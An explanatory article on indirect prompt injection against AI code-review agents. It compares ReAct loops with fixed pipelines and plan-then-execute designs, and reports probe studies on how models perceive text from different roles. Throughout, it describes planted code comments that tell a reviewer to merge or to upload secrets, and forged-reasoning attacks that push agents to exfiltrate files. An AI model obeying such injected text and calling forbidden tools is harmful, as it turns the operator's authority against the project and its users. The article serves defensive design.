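# How Instructions Hidden in Reviewed Content Can Make an AI Agent Call a Forbidden Tool

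## How a code-reviewing agent reads text and calls tools

An AI code reviewer is software that uses a language model to read a proposed change to a program and comment on it. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider writes an instruction into material the model will read, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the people who run the reviewer. On a public project, anyone can submit material for review. Many reviewers can also take actions beyond commenting, such as opening other files, querying other services or accepting the change into the project, so a sentence hidden in code can trigger an action that the project's owners have forbidden.

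These reviewers are widely used. The code-hosting company GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its own reviewer, Copilot code review, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026. More than 12,000 organisations had it review every proposed change automatically.

### Pull requests, workflows and tokens

Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository and work on parallel versions of it called branches. As GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, a pull request proposes merging the changes on one branch into another. The target is usually the main branch. The pull request has a title, a description and a diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Other people discuss it and comment on particular lines. If they are satisfied, someone with permission merges it, and the new code becomes part of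 the project.

Open-source projects favour letting newcomers prepare a change on their own copy of the repository and then propose it, which, as GitHub notes, lets people work without coordinating beforehand. A stranger may therefore have written everything in the diff a reviewer reads, including the code comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program.

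A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically on an event, such as somebody opening a pull request. It runs on a runner, usually a virtual machine that exists only for that job. According to a June 2026 Microsoft analysis of AI tools in workflows, a runner may hold the repository's files, the text of the pull request, and credentials for GitHub, for cloud services and for publishing software packages. Many of these credentials are access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Each token carries a set of permissions, such as reading files, commenting or merging. GitHub checks the token but not the program's reason for sending the request.

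Engineers designed workflows for scripts that do the same thing every time, such as running tests or building a release. AI reviewers now often run in workflows too, including Copilot code review, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). Microsoft reports that other vendors' tools commonly copy text from the pull request into the model's prompt, then act on the model's output.

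### Model, harness and tool call

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between requests and cannot open a file. To make an agent, developers connect the model to ordinary software called a harness, which builds the prompt, offers the model a set of tools and executes the tool calls it requests. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) warns that usage is unsettled. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the prompt and tool descriptions, while the makers of coding agents tend to use "harness" for everything except the model.

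A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. The harness first sends the model the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The tool list also reaches the model as text. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's system inserts the function definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on.

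The model then answers in prose or with a tool call. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier, the name of the tool and an input, for instance the tool `read_diff` with the number of a pull request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", so the harness has to parse the call, find the function with that name and run it.

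The harness then adds the function's output to the conversation, labelled with the call's identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the instructions, request, call and result. The cycle repeats if the model makes another call, and the harness usually stops when the model gives a final reply.

In Anthropic's format, the tool result travels in a message with the role "user", the same role as the person's own request, though inside a block that marks it as a tool result. Results also accumulate in the context. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes this as a cost problem, in which a reviewer read too widely and carried every file it had opened into its later reasoning. Accumulation also helps an attacker, because a planted sentence that enters the context at the second step is normally still there at the tenth.

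### ReAct loops and fixed pipelines

The cycle of calling, reading and calling again has a standard name. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations of what the actions returned. In their notation the agent at step *t* has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

which is everything it has observed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far, and it picks its next action from a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. Their addition was to count a written thought as an action too. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and so influences what follows.

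The researchers tested this on questions that a model could answer by searching Wikipedia. On one set of questions, the model got 27.4% of answers exactly right with the reasoning steps and 25.7% with actions alone. When the researchers reviewed a sample of failed runs by hand, they attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Even without an attacker, what a tool returned affected the model's later steps, as expected from the formula, since the latest observation is part of *c*ₜ.

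Rashidi (2026) notes in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that ReAct loops now generally run through the tool-calling interfaces described above. Copilot code review is an example. GitHub's engineers describe a reviewer that starts from the diff, forms a question about it, searches the repository for file names or matching text, and then opens the lines it needs. If the diff changes a function that checks permissions, the agent next finds and reads the code that calls that function. It also follows links to related issues and other pull requests. Its route isn't programmed in advance because each step depends on what the agent finds.

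By December 2026, one change could go through several such reviewers, all starting from the same diff. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GitHub's cheapest tier uses four reviewers and its most thorough tier uses eight, and that they work independently before the system combines their findings.

In a fixed pipeline, ordinary code sets which tools run and in what order, and the model only fills in text or values. Such a reviewer might fetch the diff, send it to the model with a request for comments, and post whatever comes back. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between systems that follow predefined code paths, which it calls "workflows" (unrelated to GitHub's workflows), and systems in which the model directs its own use of tools. Anthropic recommends predefined paths for well-defined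 tasks because they are predictable, and model-directed systems for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. A code reviewer could be built either way, and the choice affects security as well as quality.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the model's prompt. The attacker is usually a user trying to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in other content the agent reads. The user may be innocent and may never see the instruction.

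Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person talking to the model. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application fetches web pages, emails or documents and puts them in the prompt, anyone who can write such a document can give the model instructions remotely. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own, and they listed code repositories among the places where an attacker could leave a prompt. Their central point was that fetching outside text blurs the line between data and instructions. A conventional program processes a fetched document as data, but they argued that when a language model processes untrusted text, it comes close to executing untrusted code, because it follows instructions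 written in plain language.

This puts the agent in the position of a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare in the 1970s. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

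Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to keep them separate. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both name a file and grant access to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

A code reviewer closely parallels Hardy's compiler, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) draws the same parallel for AI agents in general. A stranger who opens a pull request cannot merge it, but a reviewer holding a token with merge permission can. The stranger contributes only text, and the danger is that the reviewer will use the operator's authority to carry out the stranger's request. Hardy could identify the permission that made a correct compiler dangerous, but an agent's confusion arises while the model is working out its next output,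 and there is no comparable line of code to inspect.

### What counts as a forbidden tool call

A forbidden tool call is one that the operator's rules or the user's task excludes, whether or not the harness would block it. This definition covers three different situations, and you can't infer much about one from measurements of another.

Sometimes the ban exists only in the prompt. OpenAI advises developers to describe in the system prompt when the model should and should not use each function. This is sensible advice for steering a model in normal use, but the resulting rule is more text in the context. The tool is still on the list of available tools, so if the model calls it anyway, the harness runs the call.

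An agent can misuse a tool it is permitted to call. For example, a code-reviewing agent has to be able to post comments, but it could read a private configuration file and post the contents under a public pull request. A list of approved tools would not block this, because commenting is allowed and the call looks like the agent's other comments. The call is wrong because it doesn't fit the task.

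Sometimes the harness, or the service behind it, blocks a tool call. OpenAI's interface has a setting that limits the model to a chosen subset of its tools. GitHub (2026) limits Copilot code review to read-only calls when it uses outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. If an agent's token lacks merge permission, GitHub rejects its attempt to merge. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describe a pull request containing a code comment with instructions for AI reviewers to upload a secret key. Limiting which files the agent can open stops it from reading the key, and limiting its network access stops the upload. The harness can also ask a human to approve a call, but this helps only if the person reads the request.

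Where such a limit holds, the attacker can at most get the model to attempt the forbidden call. The attempt still shows that the injected text changed the model's tool calls. The run may also continue, because the harness can return an error message as the result of the failed call, leaving the planted instruction in the model's context. Because a requested merge can fail, tests that count requested merges and tests that count completed ones can report different rates for the same agent.

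### A reviewer with four tools

In one example, the maintainers of a public software library run an AI reviewer as a ReAct loop. A workflow starts the reviewer whenever someone opens a pull request, and the harness gives the model four tools.

| Tool | What the harness does | What returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| `read_diff` | Fetches the changed lines of the pull request | Text that the contributor wrote |
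| `read_file` | Opens a file at the path the model gives | The contents of that file |
| `post_comment` | Publishes the model's text under the pull request | A confirmation |
| `merge_pull_request` | Merges the change into the main branch | A confirmation |

Existing products already let AI agents read, manage and merge pull requests. GitHub offers outside agents a server that includes a tool for reading pull requests and their diffs (GitHub, 2025). It also advertises the server for creating, updating and managing pull requests (GitHub, 2026). Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes Agent Merge, a feature that follows a pull request through its checks and can merge it if the developers allow it.

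In the example, the maintainers use the system prompt to instruct the model to review the change, post its findings as comments and never merge. But they have left `merge_pull_request` on the tool list, perhaps because another job uses the same harness. The token on the runner also has permission to merge, so the ban exists only in the prompt.

A stranger opens a pull request that fixes a real bug in how the library reads dates. The stranger also adds a code comment telling automated reviewers that the change is ready and that they should merge it. The comment has no effect on the program, and a maintainer skimming the diff might well miss it.

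When the workflow starts, the model receives the system prompt, the four tool definitions and a request to review the new pull request. It first outputs a call to `read_diff`. The harness fetches the diff, appends it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the prompt and the request are *o*₁, the call is *a*₁, and the diff, which includes the stranger's comment, is *o*₂. The model must then produce *a*₂ from a context that contains both the maintainers' instruction not to merge and the stranger's request to merge.

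## Why a fixed sequence of tool calls resists injected instructions

The stranger's comment can cause a merge only if it can affect which tool the harness runs next. A ReAct loop allows this because the model picks each tool after reading what the earlier tools returned. A developer picked the tools in a fixed pipeline before the pull request existed, so the comment can't change which ones run.

### Untrusted text as an input to tool choice

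In Yao and colleagues' formula, a ReAct agent chooses each action based on a context that includes every earlier tool result. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) specifies that the agent chooses both the tool and the tool's input. When the first result is a diff, the person who wrote the diff has therefore supplied part of the context the agent uses to choose its next tool.

The maintainers' ban on merging is an input to the same function. An application can label some text as trusted and the rest as untrusted, but *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that the model takes in both as one sequence and each token it produces depends on both.

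For a fixed pipeline, let *q* be everything the operator controls (the program, the system prompt and the request), let *u* be the untrusted content, and let *N*(*q*, *u*) be the sequence of tool names that the harness runs. Then

*N*(*q*, *u*) = *N*(*q*, *u*′) for every *u* and *u*′.

Changing the untrusted content *u* cannot change the sequence of tool names *N*, because the program contains the names as constants and does not use *u* to calculate *N*. This holds for any model, even one that obeys every instruction it reads.

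Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference and usually apply it to secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines it as the requirement that two runs that differ only in their secret inputs look identical to an observer. Here the untrusted text replaces the secret inputs, and the list of tool names replaces what the observer sees.

A ReAct loop normally fails the noninterference test even when nobody attacks it, because untrusted content changes its tool calls. For example, a reviewer might open three extra files for one diff and none for another, as its operators want. Noninterference is sufficient for resistance but not necessary, because a loop whose model ignored every planted instruction would be safe and would still fail the test.

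For this reason, researchers who work on useful agents tend to accept weaker guarantees. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reject full noninterference for secrets because it would in effect forbid an agent to write anything public after a call that might have read something private. Dongol proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

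In Dongol's example, a user allows an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by planting an instruction to send the calendar, since an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it, but does gain something by planting an instruction to include a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code. This standard is less strict than noninterference, but it still requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, since there is no reference agent to compare them with.

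### The same pull request in both designs

In the ReAct loop, the harness has just returned the diff, and the model must produce its second call. Without the stranger's comment, it might call `read_file` to see which code uses the date function and then call `post_comment`. If it follows the comment as an instruction, it outputs a call to `merge_pull_request` with the pull request's number. The harness runs the call, and GitHub accepts it because the token has merge permission. If the model ignores the comment at the second call, the comment is still in its input at the third, fourth and fifth.

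In *Position*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) object to ReAct loops in web-browsing agents mainly because the attacker's text arrives just when the model is choosing what to do. Better tools don't help. In their example, an agent reads the comments on a repository, and one of them causes it to call a function that deletes the repository. The call has the right format and the function works as documented, so the only problem is that the user never asked for the call.

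Suppose the maintainers had built the reviewer as a fixed pipeline. Their program calls `read_diff`, sends the diff to the model with a request for a review and no list of tools, and passes the reply to `post_comment`. Suppose the model follows the instructions in the stranger's comment and replies with a correctly formatted request to merge. The program doesn't look for tool calls in the reply, so it posts the request as a text comment under the pull request, where the maintainers can see it. Even if the token has permission to merge, nothing is merged, because the program has no code that uses that permission.

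### Counting the possible sequences

One way to compare the designs is to count the sequences of tool names that the harness would allow. Five calls with four choices each give 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences. Of these, 3⁵ = 243 never include a merge, so the other 781 include at least one.

| Design | Possible sequences of tool names | Sequences with a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of five calls over four tools | 1,024 | 781 |
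| The same loop without the merge tool | 243 | 0 |
| Pipeline with two yes-or-no branches | At most 4 | As many as the developer wrote |
| Pipeline without branches | 1 | 0, unless the developer wrote one |

These counts include every possible sequence, however unlikely. The 1,024 include absurd reviews that a competent model would almost never produce, such as five comments in a row from an agent that has read nothing. But the count does show how much the operator is relying on the model. In the loop with all four tools, only the model's behaviour prevents the stranger from triggering one of the 781 sequences that break the rule.

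A pipeline can branch on untrusted data and still be easy to check. For example, the program might skip `read_file` if the model classifies a change as documentation-only, and post a second comment for the security team if the model classifies it as dangerous. A stranger who controlled both classifications could choose among four sequences of tool calls, but the developer wrote all four and can confirm that none of them merges the change. If the second branch instead merged any change classified as safe, two of the four sequences would contain a merge, and the stranger could select one.

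The table also shows that removing the merge tool prevents the agent from merging, even without a fixed sequence of tool calls. This is the simplest remedy when there is a single forbidden tool and the task never needs it, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the remaining tools.

### Designs between the loop and the pipeline

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that give the model more freedom than a fixed pipeline but less than a loop. All follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

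The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the action's output, so text planted in that output cannot reach it. This suits a customer service bot that sends people to the right settings page. A code-review agent has to read the code, so it could use an action selector only to interpret the initial request, such as turning a maintainer's message into "run the review" or "run the tests".

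In plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole list of calls from the user's request before it reads the content under review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email a named address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change that address, though it can change the body of the email. They call this a form of control flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also treats finishing the plan early as the main security benefit of the pattern.

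A reviewer that starts whenever someone opens a pull request has the same task every time, so the developer might as well write the plan once as a fixed pipeline. Having a model write the plan becomes worthwhile when maintainers type varied requests, such as asking for a comparison of two pull requests.

Another design uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool by name, and ordinary code fills in the contents when it makes the call.

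Sometimes the privileged model needs information about the contents before it can continue. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may return only true or false to the privileged model. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the privileged model reading it. The emails have then influenced the choice of tools by one bit. Two such answers allow at most four sequences, as in the branching reviewer above. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry, from true or false, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then let the agent act on a narrow answer but not on free text from the same source.

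The privileged model can also write a complete program, with loops and branches, before any untrusted text arrives. CaMeL is the best-known system that works this way. Piet and colleagues propose the same approach for web agents and call it compile-and-execute. Their design rules out control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker makes the agent take actions outside its program, but it still allows outcome manipulation, in which the attacker changes a value in the program or which branch it takes.

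The guarantee is slightly weaker for a program with loops. If the program opens every changed file, a stranger who changes forty files causes forty calls to `read_file`, so the sequence of tool names is no longer constant. The stranger still can't add a tool that isn't in the program or move a call to a place where the developer didn't put it.

### Where the guarantee lapses

Writing a plan doesn't by itself stop the model from departing from it. Dongol's simplest case is an agent whose plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email and display a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a URL on the attacker's site that includes the account number. The plan contains no fetch, but the model can request one while writing the summary, and a harness that runs whatever the model requests will leak the number.

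Dongol's remedy is a monitor that withdraws the fetch tool. Dongol proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. The theorem covers any plan and assumes that each injection produces a single call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tool later isn't enough. If the agent reads the attacker's email and then a secret before the monitor acts, a planted call can leak the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If the monitor acts after the email but before the secret, the agent can still leak whatever it already had in memory.

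The maintainers in the four-tool example could withdraw `merge_pull_request` before the first `read_diff` without affecting the review, since a review never merges. They couldn't withdraw `post_comment` then, because a reviewer has to comment after reading. Dongol's theorem is about leaks, and a merge need not leak anything, but a harness that has withdrawn the merge tool will still reject the call. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend going further and giving the agent only the tool that its current step needs. For instance, while the agent is adding up costs, it should have a calculator and no way to send email.

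The planner's input must also be trustworthy. If a workflow copies the pull request's title into the prompt before the model writes its plan, the stranger who wrote the title can influence the plan, and the harness will then enforce it.

Replanning causes a similar problem. An agent that hits an error halfway through often does better if it can see what went wrong and revise its remaining steps, which is why Del Rosario and colleagues recommend replanning. But if the planner reads the failed tool's raw output, untrusted text can again influence which tools the agent calls. The same happens when each step of the plan goes to a small ReAct agent, which they list as one way to build the executor. The order of the steps is then fixed, but untrusted text can still influence the calls within each step, so the protection depends on which tools that small agent can call.

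Piet and colleagues suggest safer ways to handle failure. The program can stop and report the error to the user. It can write a new plan from trusted information alone, such as an error code and the user's clarification. Or, if the user agrees, it can switch to a loop with reduced powers, such as one with read-only tools.

Fixing the sequence of tool calls gives little protection if one of the tools can do almost anything. A shell, for example, runs any command the operating system accepts. If the plan is to call the shell and then post a comment, planted text could determine the command while every run still satisfied noninterference exactly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show that narrower tools can have the same defect. In their example, a file assistant commits to using only the standard commands for finding and moving files, but an attacker could still have it find sensitive files and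 move them to a public network drive.

Piet and colleagues criticize the "click" tool in web browsing for the same reason, since clicking the same spot may open a product page or buy the product. In code review, a tool that runs the project's tests warrants similar caution, because a pull request can change the tests.

### What remains exposed when the guarantee holds

Fixing the sequence of tool calls prevents injected text from changing which tools run, but the text can still influence the arguments of each call. Suppose the pipeline reads the diff, lets the model name one more file to open, and then posts the model's comment. Planted text could still make the model name a private configuration file and leak its contents in the comment, as it could in an agent loop, even though the harness ran only the three calls the developer intended. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting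 which paths `read_file` accepts, but not by further restricting the order of calls.

Human approval can have the same gap if it covers the tool but not the arguments. Dongol describes an agent that reads an email and shows its user, Alice, a proposed reply. Once she approves, the agent may call the sending tool once. An injected instruction makes the model use that call to send private data first. That uses up the approval, so the harness blocks the reply Alice approved. If her approval covers the exact text, the injected call can send only what she approved.

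An attacker can also change the wording of the output. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the report can't change who receives the email but can fill it with a phishing message. Similarly, people and other AI agents read review comments, and the agents may treat them as guidance. A pipeline whose own calls are all harmless can also pass a stranger's text to a later script that does something dangerous with it.

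Planted text may also influence which branch of the program runs. In a code review example from Piet and colleagues, a program uses a model to check whether a change is valid and approves the pull request if the model outputs yes. Planted text may get the model to output yes, so the attacker could obtain the approval without adding any action to the program.

An attacker may not need an instruction for this. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term judgment manipulation for untrusted data that sways an agent's decision without the agent mistaking it for a command. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the decision an agent reaches on request *q* after reading data *d*, the paper requires *J* to depend only on the parts of *d* relevant to the task. For example, a code comment claiming that a security team has already checked the function below it contains no instruction,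 but it could make a reviewer less careful.

This requirement is much harder to enforce than a fixed order of calls. A harness can compare a tool's name with a list, but deciding which parts of a diff are relevant to its quality is the reviewer's whole job. Piet and colleagues exclude ordinary misleading content from their guarantee because, they argue, it could also deceive a person.

### Why reviewers use loops anyway

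A reviewer often cannot know which files matter until it has read the diff. If the stranger's fix changes the format the date function returns, the most serious bug may be in a billing module that expects the old format. A plan written before the pull request arrived could not have included that module. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenCodeReview* that a useful comment has to consider how a change interacts with the code that calls it, the data structures it shares and the project's conventions. A reviewer confined to the changed lines will miss most problems of that kind.

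Costa and colleagues define this distinction formally. A task is data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and final response solves it whatever the data contain, and data dependent if different data require different calls or responses. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistant jobs, they classed 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of those in the messaging application Slack.

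Piet and colleagues' results for WebArena, a collection of 860 tasks on simulated websites, were more favourable to advance planning. They judged that a program written in advance could complete every task without replanning. The program would need no model at run time for 81% of the tasks and would need quarantined models to interpret text for the other 19%.

The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because they classify some tasks differently. Costa and colleagues treat a task such as "create an event if someone has proposed a meeting" as data dependent, while Piet and colleagues accept it as a program with a branch. The WebArena figure also comes from labels that six annotators agreed on, without running an agent. It is based on the assumption that every website offers a complete and trustworthy programming interface, but the existing interface of WebArena's discussion forum supports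 only a third of the forum's tasks. The examples from GitLab, the code-hosting site in the set, are routine tasks such as replying to a comment or copying a repository. Following a bug through unfamiliar code is closer to the exploratory work for which Piet and colleagues concede that ReAct is better.

They also concede that programs written in advance handle surprises badly. If a user misspells "furniture" in a request, the program searches for the misspelled word, finds nothing and stops, while an agent running in a loop would see the empty result and try again. They suggest writing recovery steps into the program or asking the user to clarify beforehand, but both require someone to foresee the problem.

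The two-model design is hard to apply to code review. For a coding assistant that consults outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model reduce the documentation to a strictly formatted description of functions, with method names limited to, for example, 30 characters. Few planted instructions would survive this reduction. But a reviewing agent can't work from such a summary, because the defects it is looking for are in the code that the summary leaves out.

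A pipeline can fix the sequence of tool names and still let the model explore. It could call `read_diff` once, `read_file` five times and `post_comment` once, with the model choosing each path after seeing the previous file. The model could then follow the date function to the billing module, though it would sometimes open files it didn't need and sometimes run out of reads too soon. The stranger could influence which files it opened, so the configuration-file problem would remain, but no planted text could produce a merge.

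### Two reviewers that combine fixed steps with loops

OpenCodeReview, which Li and colleagues built mainly at Alibaba, runs an agent loop inside a fixed sequence of steps. Ordinary code first selects the changed files to review and the written criteria that apply to each. It then starts one ReAct agent per file. Each agent has six tools, for reading a file, finding a file by name, searching the code, viewing the diff of another changed file, recording a comment and declaring the job finished. It has no shell. It runs for at most 30 rounds, and each reading tool limits how much it returns. Finally, a separate model call, which can't write comments, compares the agents' comments with the diff and removes any that the diff contradicts.

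The design barely restricts the sequence of calls the agent can make. With one call per round, the five tools other than "finished" allow 5³⁰ sequences of 30 calls, or about 9 × 10²⁰. None of them includes a merge, because the agent has no merge tool. Preventing a forbidden call like this depends far more on which tools the agent has than on how many sequences it can call them in.

Planted text can still affect the review. An agent reviewing one file can open the diff of another, which exposes it to any instruction hidden there. The final filter also reads the stranger's diff, and planted text might cause it to delete an accurate warning. The review criteria can come from a rule file stored in the repository. If the system read that file from the pull request instead of the main branch, a stranger could rewrite the criteria and the list of files to skip.

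Li and colleagues chose these limits to make reviews cheaper and more consistent, and their evaluation measures quality and cost, not resistance to attack. The results suggest that limiting a reviewer need not make it worse. They tested OpenCodeReview on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. Using the same model, Claude 4.6 Opus, OpenCodeReview scored 25.1% on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, against 11.6% for the review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and used about one-fifteenth as many tokens. Claude Code found more of the known problems, 28.9% against 20.0%, but only 7% of its comments matched an expert's, compared with 34% for OpenCodeReview. Because the systems differ in several ways, the results can't show how much of the gain came from the fixed steps or the smaller set of tools.

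Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, used a different mixture. They wanted to know whether poorly structured code takes more tokens to review, so they needed the same procedure for all 465 pull requests in their sample. Four agents review each change, one each for security, performance, design and logic. Each runs its own loop, and guards in the harness stop it if it gets stuck. These agents can read and search the repository but can't edit it. A fifth agent then receives all their comments and the pull request's stated purpose, and edits the code to fix the reported problems.

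The five agents always run in the same order, but the tool calls inside each loop can vary between runs. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next token each time and still expected runs to differ, because one different tool call changes everything the agent does afterwards. They repeated the procedure on 27 pull requests to measure that variation. An attacker would exploit this sensitivity, because an injected instruction needs to change only one call to alter what the agent reads next.

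Separating reading from editing prevents planted text from making the four reviewing agents change a file. The fifth agent is more vulnerable because it has the editing tools, and planted text can reach it through the pull request description, the code it opens, or a reviewer's comment that repeats the text. In the study, a bad edit would not have reached the project, because the researchers deleted the working copy after each run. A team that let the fifth agent send its edits back to the project would need to restrict that agent separately, for example by limiting which files it could change.

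## Measurements inside models: why text in a tool result is taken as a command

In a ReAct loop, the stranger's comment leads to a merge only if the model treats it as something to act on, even though the harness has labelled it as part of a tool result. Several groups of researchers have looked inside models to find out how much that label affects the way a model treats the text.

### One stream of tokens with ranked roles

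A model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool, and many recent models have another for the reasoning they write before replying. These role tags are tokens like the rest. They can influence how the model processes the text that follows, but they don't isolate it from the rest of the sequence.

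Developers therefore train models to rank the roles. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that system messages should override user messages, and user messages should override tool outputs. They generated prompts with conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked one. This training also made the model more resistant to prompt injection. Under this ranking, the maintainers' ban on merging should easily override the stranger's request, because the ban is in the system prompt and the request is in a tool result.

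A model also has to work out which text is an instruction, and that depends on the task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email in which someone asks when a product will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is only content to report, but if the user wants the agent to answer new emails, it becomes a request to act on, unless the system prompt forbids it.

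### Perceiving a source and recognising an attack

Suppose the reviewer reads the stranger's comment and doesn't merge. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. The model may have recognized that the comment came from a tool, and so should ignore any command in it, however worded. Or the comment may have resembled attacks in its training data. That protection is weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the request until it no longer resembles them.

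Both models would behave identically on a test of familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues think that current models rely mainly on recognition, partly because human attackers routinely defeat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. To test this, they forged the model's own reasoning, an attack that should work only if the model mistakes where a piece of text came from.

### Forged reasoning

In the agent version of the test, an agent with a shell had to summarise a Wikipedia page while its workspace contained a file of secrets. Hidden text in the page told it to upload the file. In half the runs, the researchers added a paragraph that imitated the model's reasoning style and concluded that the upload was allowed. Each condition used 100 pages. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With the forged reasoning,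 success rose to 56–70% on every model tested. These figures count attempted uploads, whether or not the file arrived.

The researchers also put forged reasoning into ordinary chat messages that made harmful requests. An absurd justification, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded about as often as a plausible one (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument seems to have made little difference. Style mattered a great deal, since success fell from 61% to 10% when another model reworded each forgery in ordinary prose but kept its argument. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing just the phrase "The user", which is typical of that model's reasoning, cut success from 61% to 42%.

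This is causal evidence that wording affects compliance, since the researchers changed the wording and kept the request the same. But it comes from chat messages, not tool results. Rewording also changes several features of a text at once, so the experiment alone can't establish that style affects compliance by making the model misidentify the text's role.

### What the role probes measured

For more direct evidence, Ye and colleagues examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer of processing. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's role from its hidden state. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data, because text under a user tag also sounds like a user. So the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five role tags. The passages were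 identical across tags, so a probe could learn only the difference the tag made. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, they defined

Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*ₜ),

the probability the probe assigns to the user role. They defined Toolness and the other scores in the same way.

They then changed the tags in 200 real conversations and applied the probes. If tags determined the role, putting a user's words under a tool tag would bring Userness close to zero and Toolness close to 100%.

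| Model | Userness under a user tag | Userness under a tool tag | Toolness under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The probes responded mostly to style even though they had learned nothing about it. This suggests that these models represent "has a user tag" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way.

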